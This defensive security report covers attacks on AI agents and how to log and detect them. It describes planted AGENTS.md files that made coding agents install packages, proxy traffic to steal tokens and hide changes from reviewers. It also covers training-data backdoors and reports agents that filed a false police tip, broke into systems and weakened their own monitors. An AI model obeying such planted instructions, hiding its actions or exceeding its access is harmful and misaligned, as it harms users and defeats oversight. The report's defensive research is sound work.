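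Instruction files need the same monitoring. AGENTS.md is a plain text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents, and agents treat its contents as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library wrote its own AGENTS.md during project setup. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little risk beyond that of the compromised library, which could already run code. OpenAI's point is fair for the initial access, but the file also led the agent to hide a change from the person reviewing its work. NVIDIA recommends using endpoint security tools to alert on unexpected changes to these files.

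### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026 (the date given in Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行*, 2026), the security firm Forever Security described a malicious AGENTS.md file found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The firm found the file after its software stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious npm package, function-color. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Nobody knows how it got into the folder, but the researchers assume that a website saved it, since a browser can put a file in Downloads without a click from the user. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

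The remaining findings come from the firm's tests. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task of any kind, it changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file in more than 90 per cent of attempts. In most attempts, the package was a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there.

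The researchers also wrote their own file for Anthropic's Claude Code, with an instruction to send its traffic through a server they controlled. Claude Code did so about half the time, and the researchers could then copy the user's login token and take over the account. Help Net Security gives these rates without the number of attempts, so they show that the attack works but don't support a close comparison of the two products.

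The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. They are right that no single error explains the attack. The 2025 flaw in Codex, by contrast, could be fixed by adding a missing approval step. But the comparison with browsers doesn't excuse the makers from doing more, since browser makers warn users about known phishing pages. An agent's maker could have the agent treat the Downloads folder as untrusted by default, or require a person's approval before the agent edits its own settings. The second change would fit the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

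For now, users have to defend themselves. The researchers advise against starting any coding agent in Downloads, which about half of Forever's customers do. They also advise users to read any instruction files written by someone else, including those in a newly copied repository, and to leave approval prompts switched on. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* adds that they recommend checking the agent's settings for a proxy or web address that the user didn't set. Anyone who finds a planted file should assume the login token has leaked and replace it.

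### Giving each agent its own short-lived credential

An attacker can use a stolen token for as long as it remains valid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. The example assistant would have an account separate from the employee's. When the employee asks for a summary, the firm's identity system issues a token that lets the assistant read that employee's mail for a few minutes but not send anything. Sending requires a second token, which the system issues after the employee approves the recipient.

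The identity system would then record who approved the 9.12 message, but still not whether a stranger's email had prompted it.

Making credentials expire also limits the damage when someone publishes them by accident. Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 accidentally included a settings file from Claude Code, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. Roughly one in 13 of those files still contained working credentials.

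A short token lifetime gives less protection against promptware, which acts through the agent while the token is valid, so it matters more which systems the token can reach. On the workstation in Corelight's lab, tool servers made over 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. An attacker with that access may need only a few minutes to do serious harm.

### Model files that contain code

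A firm that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are published by the developer) has two risks to check for. The first is ordinary malicious code in the file. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading the file can run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model.

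Scanners can find this code because it has to be in the file. They list the functions that a pickle file would call, without loading it, and flag any that a model doesn't need. But in February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. The safetensors format is safer because it holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. A model's repository may still include separate Python code, which needs its own scan. The first load should take place on an isolated machine without credentials.

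### Backdoors that a model has learned

The second risk is a backdoor in the weights. Changing the file format doesn't remove it. A file scanner can't detect it either, because the weights that produce the hidden behaviour look like all the others.

Implanting a backdoor may take surprisingly few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They counted a backdoor as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

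The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably with 100. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

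Making a model produce gibberish is not a very useful attack. The researchers left open whether a similar number of documents would work in larger models or implant subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code when triggered. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and the effect has to survive later training. For a firm choosing a model, the result is mainly a reason to rely less on the publisher's reputation, since even a reputable publisher could have collected the poisoned text without knowing.

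Microsoft researchers have had some success in finding backdoors of this kind. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat memorised training text, then searches the output for recurring fragments that might be triggers. It feeds each fragment back to the model and measures whether the model's internal attention and range of likely answers change as they would for a trigger. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or further training of the model.

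When the researchers tested the scanner on models they knew to be backdoored, it detected 36 of the 41 whose backdoor produced one fixed sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13. The scanner is also worse at finding backdoors that produce varied answers than those with a fixed output. A clean result therefore makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

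The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a firm that rents a model from a provider cannot use the scanner. That firm can ask the provider how it tests for backdoors, but its main protection is again to limit the assistant's privileges.

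## What to record, and how long to keep it

No check before use catches every backdoor or hostile skill, so a firm also needs records that show afterwards what an agent read, produced and did. Saul (2026), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to attacks, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that customers with AI systems lack logs of prompts and outputs, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. He gives no figures for how common this is, but he points out that nobody can create these records after the incident.

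### The fields that reconstruct an incident

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework of 27 October 2025 lists twelve fields to log. In an invented log for the example assistant, one of the morning's emails contains hidden instructions to send a document to an outside address, and the assistant sends a message at 9.12. Eight of the twelve fields are enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

| Time | Log entry | Field | What an investigator would lose without it |
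|---|---|---|---|
| 09.10.41 | Employee 212 starts a session; the assistant acts through its own account, assistant-04 | Identity | Whose session it was, and whether the person or the assistant acted |
| 09.10.42 | Request to summarise the morning's messages | Prompt text | Evidence that the employee never asked for anything to be sent |
| 09.10.43 | Provider and exact version of the model | Model version | Which model to test, and whether an update came just before the incident |
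| 09.10.46 | Fourteen messages enter the context window, including number 8809 from an outside sender | Retrieved documents | The poisoned mail |
| 09.11.30 | Model output asking to open a file of supplier accounts | Completion text | The point at which the model left the employee's task |
| 09.12.04 | The mail tool sends the file to an outside address | Tool calls | What left the firm, and where it went |
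| 09.12.10 | Summary of 13 messages, with no mention of the one sent | Completion text | The fact that the assistant told the employee nothing about it |
| Every entry | Session 7F3 | Session identifier | The link between these entries and no others |

The eighth field is the timestamp, which puts the entries in order. Without the session identifier, an investigator would have to match entries by time alone, and that becomes guesswork if thirty employees are using the assistant at once.

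A log of tool calls can leave out the poisoned mail. The coalition describes the retrieved-documents field in terms of document search, and its tool-call field covers the tools an agent invokes, but this assistant fetches mail through a tool. A log of only the tool's name and arguments would show that the assistant searched the inbox at 9.10, but not what the search returned. The firm therefore needs to log the returned text too, or at least an identifier and a hash for each message.

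A log of what the employee typed is also incomplete, because the model read the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and any stored memories as well. The coalition wants investigators to be able to retrieve the developer's instructions and the model's settings, although neither has its own field among the twelve. In July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. Someone judging whether the model broke its rules needs the exact wording of the instructions it had that day.

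The log should also include refused actions. Under the US agencies' October 2026 practices, as summarised by National Law Review, organisations should preserve rejected tool calls where an investigation needs them. If a filter had blocked the assistant's first attempt to send the file, that refusal might have been the earliest clear sign of trouble.

The log has to contain the original outputs because a model may answer the same input differently the next time. Token counts, response times and measures of drift (gradual change in a model's inputs or outputs) are mainly useful for raising alerts. Logging the confidence score is harder to justify.

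### Confidence scores and stated reasoning

The coalition says that a very low confidence score can signal adversarial influence, and that an unusually high score on manipulated input could reveal an attempt to evade the model. This makes some sense for a classifier, which might give a 97 per cent probability that an image shows a road sign. A language model instead assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a score for the whole answer, but it depends heavily on length. If every token had a probability of 95 per cent, a 20-token answer would score about 36 per cent and a 200-token answer about 0.0035 per cent.

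Averaging over the length removes that distortion, but the score still measures how predictable the wording was, not whether anyone had authorised the action. A clearly written hostile instruction could make the assistant's request to send the file very predictable. Many harmless answers will score low because the model could have phrased them in several ways. A firm that already receives token probabilities can keep them, but a high score isn't a sign that the assistant was working normally. Scores from a separate injection detector are more useful if the log names the detector and its version.

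Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A record of that reasoning proves that the model produced the text before the tool call. If the reasoning at 9.11 repeats a phrase from message 8809, the investigator has good reason to read that message first.

The model's written reasoning doesn't prove why it acted. That reasoning is also generated text and may omit things that influenced the action, so the email could have played a part even if the reasoning never mentions it. Hostile text can also shape the explanation. In NVIDIA's test, a planted file contained an instruction for a coding agent to leave a change out of its summary. The agencies recommend retaining reasoning traces, but they also want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them. An investigator could get better evidence of the cause by replaying the session many times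 with and without message 8809 and comparing how often the assistant sends the file. That requires a complete copy of what the model read.

### Records outside the agent's control

The agencies' practices recommend monitoring at four layers. In a December 2026 article for TechRadar, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga argues that they left out a fifth, identity. For the 9.12 message, the five layers would provide the following:

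| Layer | Useful records | Who is likely to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs and any written reasoning | The provider, or the firm if it logs each call |
| Harness (the software around the model) | Tool calls, their results, refusals and approvals | The firm or the assistant's vendor |
| Host | Programs run and files changed on the machine | Whoever runs the machine |
| Network | Connections, their times and the amount of data sent | Whoever runs the network |
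| Identity | Which account obtained an access token, what it allowed and when it expired | The firm's login system |

He uses "identity records" to mean records of service accounts, API tokens and OAuth grants (permissions for one application to act in another on a user's behalf). A deployed agent acts through these. If a vendor hosts the firm's assistant and holds everything in the first four rows, the firm would have to start its investigation from its login records and the mail server's log.

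The omission is easier to understand because the document is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. They run the machines themselves and can watch the model directly. Elsewhere, the practices cover identity by calling for minimal access rights and for revoking credentials after an incident. But the agencies say deployers may use the practices too, and a deployer that copied the four layers into a monitoring plan would miss the records it can most easily get. Saul warns that incident response teams' inventories often omit the service accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create.

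The Mitiga executive also wants logs kept beyond the agent's reach because, he says, agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. He would check an agent's account of its actions. The agencies also say that agents must not be able to interfere with monitoring or logs. The example assistant should therefore have no permission to write to the log store, and the harness should send each entry there immediately instead of leaving it on a machine the assistant can change.

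In the Philadelphia case, police could confirm the submission from their own records, without relying on Anthropic's logs. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that they found the original tip in their website's records and the resulting email in a spam folder. However, the tip appeared to come from a human witness, and police learned only from Anthropic that a model had written it. An investigator usually needs the receiver's records to establish what arrived and the operator's records to establish what produced it.

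CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026, applies the same caution to the security team's own tools. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA advises against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in the central log search system, because processing during import may remove details. CISA also treats the output of AI log-analysis tools as derived data, which a team should keep linked to the original records. An AI-written timeline of the 9.12 incident would help an analyst find the original entries but couldn't replace them.

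Every system needs to record a shared session identifier so that a firm can link entries from different layers. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording the steps of a job as it passes between programs, provides a way to do this. *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*, from Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring, recommends OpenTelemetry traces for every model call, tool call, retrieval and use of a credential. The standard's conventions for generative AI give these records common field names. In 2025 the conventions were still in development and made saving prompt and output text optional, so a firm could adopt them and still have no copy of the poisoned mail. A firm should check which version its tools follow and whether those tools save the text.

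### What NIST found missing

NIST's report on its May workshop, published in November 2026 as Internal Report 8621, supports recording more than conventional tools do. According to ExecutiveGov, monitoring of networks, endpoints and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. Workshop participants made "reasoning-layer telemetry" a technical priority. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity had warned in his talk (abstract in NIST, 2026) that the signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning.

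"Reasoning layer" could mean the prompts, fetched text and tool choices that led to an action, which the sample log already includes and a firm can start collecting now. It could also mean the model's written reasoning, which would provide useful leads but weak proof. The NIST report summarises a workshop discussion, so it doesn't measure how many investigations failed for lack of these records.

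The participants also noted that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records. They asked for contracts that include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. The example firm could ask its vendor which of the eight fields the vendor logs, how long it keeps them and how quickly it would hand them over.

NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI. That work could lead to an update of SP 800-92, NIST's guide to managing logs, or to additional material on model life-cycle events, data origins and forensic evidence. MeriTalk reports that the plans have no deadlines, so a firm choosing its log settings now can't rely on a finished NIST standard.

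### Three delays and a 90-day log

Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which the Mitiga executive calls a typical limit. He argues that this is too short, citing three delays from 2026: Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

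The police statement confirms the 72 days, dating the tip to 18 July and its discovery to 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Nine days later, on 7 October, Anthropic told the police.

The Australian figure is off by a day. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the breach to 18 June and the notification to 10 September, which makes 84 days. But it gives the breach date in American time and the notification date in Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the breach in the early hours of 19 June local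 time, so the delay was 83 days. The Google figure has weaker support because it rests on the Mitiga executive's article, which gives no exact dates.

| Event | Days after the act | Days left in a 90-day log |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic notices the false tip | 72 | 18 |
| Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police | 81 | 9 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 | 7 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 | 2 |
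| Australia's national cyber security coordinator learns of the breach | 92 | None |
| Google confirms Gemini's breach | About 120 | None |

The table applies a 90-day limit to all these cases and doesn't describe the logs that the organisations kept. Services Australia could also have stopped any deletion once it saw the email, but OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nearly 36 hours passed before staff read the message. OpenAI said in the email that its model had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to personal information. Services Australia needed its own server's records to check those statements.

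Faster notification would have left more time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August (day 54) but took another 29 days to send the email. A firm can control how long it keeps its own logs, but not how quickly an outside lab reports an incident.

Retention also has to cover the time between the arrival of hostile text and the harmful act. If message 8809 had arrived 30 days before the assistant acted on it, and the firm had learned of the incident 83 days after that, the record of the message's arrival would have been 113 days old. A 90-day log would still show that the file was sent, but not the arrival of the message that caused it.

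Saul advises firms to check that their retention period covers the average time they take to detect an incident. That is a useful minimum, but it doesn't cover incidents that take longer to detect. The three delays average about 92 days, which is still about a month shorter than the delay in the Google breach. Planning for a long delay is safer, with time added for notification and for the period when the hostile text lies dormant.

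Three publicised incidents show that 90 days can be too short a time to keep records, even when the organisation responsible eventually reports what happened. They are too few to establish how long detection usually takes. OpenAI found the Australian breach by reviewing billions of old runs, and delays found this way may be longer than most.

### Storage cost and privacy

The current baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of logs they can retrieve, which would cover all three delays. In 2021, after several agencies found that they lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds attack, the government directed agencies to keep much more data. It replaced that directive in May 2026 because storing vast amounts of data without a clear use had proved impractical and too expensive for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to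 maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). CISA now advises agencies to keep in fast storage only what analysts need to search quickly, move the rest to cheaper storage, and protect copies that may serve as evidence from alteration.

Prompt logs grow quickly if the firm saves the whole context window every time the assistant calls the model. Suppose 500 employees each give the assistant 20 tasks a day, each task involves 200 kilobytes of text, and the assistant calls the model five times per task. The log will grow by 10 gigabytes a day, or about 3.7 terabytes a year. Saving the text once per task and referring to it by hash would reduce that to about 0.7 terabytes a year.

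Privacy is a harder problem than volume. A full log of a mail assistant duplicates much of the firm's mail, including personal details and confidential documents, so an attacker who gained access to it might not need to break into the mailboxes. MeriTalk reports that NIST's participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts as evidence and protecting the information in them. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence retention with privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident.

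The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests that organisations unable to store full prompts keep either a hashed copy with the time, user and model, or a redacted version. In the 9.12 case, the firm could use a hash of message 8809 to confirm that a copy in another employee's mailbox was identical. It couldn't recover the hostile instructions from the hash if every copy had been deleted, and a version with one changed character wouldn't match the hash. Redaction would preserve most of the instructions, but software that masks email addresses might remove the address that received the file. The firm would need to exempt the recipients' addresses on outgoing mail from redaction.

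The example firm could reasonably start by keeping tool calls, identity records, session identifiers and hashes searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It could keep the full text of prompts, outputs and fetched messages encrypted in a separate store for six months, require a second person's approval to open it, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports a possible incident. Six months would cover the roughly four-month Google delay and leave about two months for text that had lain dormant. If local privacy law requires a shorter period, the firm should decide in advance which investigations it can no longer complete.

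## Detecting malicious inputs and abnormal agent actions

If the firm checks its records as they arrive, the same records that would help explain the 9.12 message months later could also trigger an alert that morning. The firm can check the text entering the context window, the answers and tool calls coming out, or the agent's behaviour over weeks. Checking the incoming text can stop an attack before it does any harm, but nobody yet knows what the model will do with that text. Checking the agent's action provides better evidence but leaves only moments to use it.

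### Rules and classifiers on inputs

A pattern rule searches incoming text for features that its author has linked to attacks, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions or text hidden from human readers. It runs quickly, uses very little compute, and lets an analyst see why it fired. But it misses reworded attacks and fires on harmless text that contains the pattern, such as a security newsletter quoting an attack.

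Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 attacked webpages, mostly built around injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real sites. Only 4,180 are of the type that tells the model to ignore previous instructions. Attackers more often gave the model a new role or a chain of steps. In 24.4 per cent of cases, the injection shared no language with the surrounding page. A detection rule could use that as a clue, though many legitimate pages mix languages. The collection started mainly from pages flagged by a classifier or simple text cues, so it probably contains too few subtle attacks.

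A classifier is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It can recognise attacks whose wording isn't covered by any written rule. It typically splits a long input into pieces, scores each piece and flags the input if the highest score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a classifier's ability to score attacks above harmless text from its ability to catch attacks at a threshold that blocks few legitimate inputs. A classifier may usually score attacks higher, yet miss too many of them at such a threshold to be usable.

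A larger language model acting as a judge can do the same job, but its results depend heavily on its prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a judge tested with four versions of its prompt caught between 11 and 93 per cent of indirect injections, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.4 to 18.9 per cent.

An input check usually can't determine whether anyone at the firm wants an instruction carried out, such as a customer's request to send a contract to a lawyer. Scanning a skill's text has the same limitation.

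### Checks on outputs

An output check examines a model's answer or tool call before the application delivers or runs it. Ordinary code can search the output for prohibited content, such as a password or a link to an unapproved site, and hold the output if it finds any.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Filtering responses in application code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that such filtering protects secrets a firm can list in advance. However, the filter has no fixed string to search for in a paraphrased contract or a slanted summary. Output filters can also miss some formats, and EchoLeak got past one by using a link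 format it didn't cover.

### Comparing tool calls with the user's request

The first step in this method is to work out what the request authorises. For example, a request for a summary covers reading mail but not sending it. Software then intercepts each tool call and compares its operation and target with what the request authorises. If they don't match, the software blocks the call or asks the employee about it. This check would have caught the assistant opening the supplier file at 9.11, before it sent anything.

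*AgentTracer* (2026) builds a scope of this kind, with an operation and an authorised target for each step of the request. AlignmentCheck, part of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), instead uses a second language model to check after every action whether it is consistent with the user's goal and the agent's earlier steps. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also gives the reviewing model the source of each argument. For the 9.12 message, this would show that the outside address came from an email and not from the employee. *Agent-Sentry* also includes text that the agent read but didn't cite, because agents sometimes follow an instruction from one source and attribute the result to the user.

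False alarms arise because people leave steps out of their requests. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for today's calendar events, which requires the agent to look up the date first. A strict comparison of the agent's actions with the request would flag this lookup, while a looser one makes it easier for attackers to present their own step as necessary. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that their strongest attacking model was better than weaker ones at making an injected step look necessary.

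Some systems run the agent twice to find out what prompted a tool call. MELON replaces the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes the same call, the instruction probably came from those results. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's calls with those of a parallel "shadow" run. Its judge is instructed to treat anything the shadow agent did as safe, so an injection that misled both agents would pass.

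These comparisons can't catch an attack that changes only the assistant's answer. If a hostile email makes the assistant leave a complaint out of its summary, there is no unusual tool call to detect.

### Baselines of each agent's behaviour

A baseline is a record of what an agent normally does. For the example assistant, the firm could record which tools it uses for each kind of task, in what order, how much data it moves and whom it writes to. After a few weeks, software can flag departures from this baseline. The 9.12 message would stand out because the assistant sent it while summarising, to an address it had never used. The method doesn't rely on recognising hostile text, so it can also catch uninstructed actions and backdoors.

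The baseline has to be specific to the task. A general assistant does so many things that nearly any single action will look normal for it, but it rarely sends mail when asked for a summary. A new agent has no history on which to base one, and a model update or new tool can change every session at once and flood analysts with alerts. Attacks that stay within the usual pattern, such as sending false bank details to a regular supplier, also get through. The software will also treat an attack as normal if it was already under way when the firm collected the baseline.

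### Canaries

A canary is a decoy file or credential that no legitimate task touches. A firm might create a document of invented supplier accounts and a password that opens nothing, place them where an intruder or a misdirected agent would look, and set an alert for any use of either. An alert is strong evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody recognised the malicious text that led to it.

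AI assistants make decoy files harder to place, because document search can pull a decoy into the context window if its text resembles the user's question. This sets off a false alarm, as can backup and indexing software when it opens the file. The firm should exclude that software's accounts from the alert and keep subjects that staff ask about out of the decoy's text. A decoy credential avoids most of the problem, since only an attempt to log in with it raises the alarm. Neither kind of decoy detects an attack that goes straight to a real file.

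Researchers also use "canary" for a secret signal inside a prompt. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, then flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. Attacks described below have beaten this method, but those tests didn't cover decoy files.

### Microsoft's playbook and the finance analyst

In March 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for detecting prompt abuse. In its invented example, a finance analyst receives an email with an ordinary-looking link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool the firm hasn't approved to summarise the article. The link's fragment, the part after the # sign, contains an attacker's instruction to make the summary highly negative. The tool includes the whole address in the model's prompt, so the analyst gets a slanted summary. No data leaves the firm and no program runs.

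The playbook's five steps are finding out which AI tools staff use, monitoring prompts, restricting access, investigating and responding, and keeping the controls up to date. Several Microsoft products supply the evidence.

| Product or log | What it contributes in this case |
|---|---|
| Defender for Cloud Apps | Shows that the analyst is using an unapproved AI tool |
| Purview | Identifies sensitive files and keeps a trail of prompts and document access |
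| CloudAppEvents | Records unusual behaviour by AI applications |
| Sentinel, Microsoft's central log search | Joins AI activity, outside web addresses and file interactions |
| Entra ID | Lets the responder block the tool or change its permissions |

Microsoft publishes no Sentinel query for the important step of joining prompt records to file-access records. A team could write one that finds prompts containing a web address with several words after the # sign, then looks for files that the same user's AI tool opened in the next ten minutes. The address alone would justify a low-priority alert, and the priority would rise if the tool opened a sensitive file soon afterwards.

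The responder then reads the prompt and the list of opened documents in Purview's audit log, and uses Entra ID to block the tool or cut its access. Microsoft's account of the response covers little beyond these steps. The responder should also search other mailboxes for the link and tell the analyst not to rely on the summary.

This attack is harder to detect than it looks in the playbook. Browsers don't send URL fragments to the website, so the instruction won't appear in the site's log or in a network record of the page request. The best copies are in the email and the tool's prompt. But Purview's data-loss controls log interactions with sensitive data, so they may not record a prompt about a news article. If the tool is unapproved, its vendor may hold the only record of the prompt. Removing fragments before they reach the model would stop this attack without the need to detect it. Microsoft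 gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the playbook, including for its signal of unusual behaviour.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm's AI applications take in 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious inputs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise an average of 9.5 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones a day, so only about 0.2 per cent of alerts will be real. Analysts spending five minutes on each alert would need more than 400 hours a day in total.

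Requiring a second signal can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose the system alerts only if an unusual tool call follows the flagged input, and that such calls follow 80 per cent of malicious inputs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the signals are independent, so that these rates are the same for flagged inputs, 50 false alerts and 7.6 real ones remain.

False flags and unusual calls probably aren't independent. A harmless email full of instructions is more likely than most to trigger the detector and to lead the assistant to do something unusual. If unusual calls follow 20 per cent of the false flags, most of the improvement disappears.

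| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| Detector and unusual call, independent | 50 | 7.6 | 13% |
| Detector and unusual call, linked | 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.8% |

Multiplying the error rates of the input detector and the action detector gives the correct combined rate only if their errors are independent. A firm can measure the link between those errors by counting how often unusual tool calls follow flagged inputs that analysts have judged harmless.

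The 80 per cent figure is also optimistic for crude attacks. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. At 4 per cent, the combined rule would report a real attack about once every two or three days. That suits an alarm meant to wake someone when an attack is working. A firm that also wants to know who is attempting attacks can put the other detections in a daily summary.

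A canary is a decoy that raises an alert when something touches it. If legitimate work touches it by accident once a day, and two of the day's ten attacks also touch it, two of its three alerts are real, but it misses the other eight attacks.

Chen and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how often suspicious pages contain an injection in practice. They started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a classifier or text cues had marked as suspicious. Three language models, voting twice each, confirmed an injection in 5.3 per cent. Around 19 in 20 of the pages were apparently harmless, though this figure doesn't describe the classifier alone, because the pool mixed two sources.

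### How detectors perform on fixed attacks

A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would be excellent by the standard of most published tests. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured fifteen detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. He replayed the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without using a language model. The tool results contained no attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. He then planted published attacks and replayed the same calls. A third set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers.

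False-alarm rates on tool results ranged from zero to over 90 per cent. PIGuard, a widely used detector, gave its maximum score to a message saying only that a password had been updated. The table shows four of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the others use a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
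|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA but was nearly useless on AgentDojo, so a buyer should not rely on BIPIA results alone. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the three test sets, but its makers had trained it on tool results with planted instructions. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. Language-model judges that knew the user's request caught 54 to 78 per cent of attacks on the two agent sets. Liu chose the thresholds on the test data, which inflates every detector's results.

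Input length also affects how well detectors work. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on Liu's tool results, but in *LongPIBench* (2026), a test with long documents, it flagged 95 per cent of harmless inputs in the email-summary task. The older Prompt Guard flagged 1 per cent of harmless inputs in that task but missed 98 per cent of the attacks. The example firm should therefore test a detector on its own mail, including long threads, before relying on it.

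Bigger models still face a trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the sixteen general models and services that Chen and colleagues tested. It caught about 96 per cent of attacked pages (calculated from its published accuracy) but flagged 14 to 15 per cent of clean ones. At that rate, a million harmless inputs would produce roughly 140,000 to 150,000 false alarms. The researchers' own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, caught more than 90 per cent of attacks and flagged 1.4 to 7.4 per cent of clean pages. However, it had trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, an advantage similar to the one Liu found behind PIGuard's BIPIA score.

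### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test replays attacks written without knowledge of the detector, but a real attacker can see an attempt fail and try another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve defences whose reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. The automated attacks used the result of each attempt to choose the next. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

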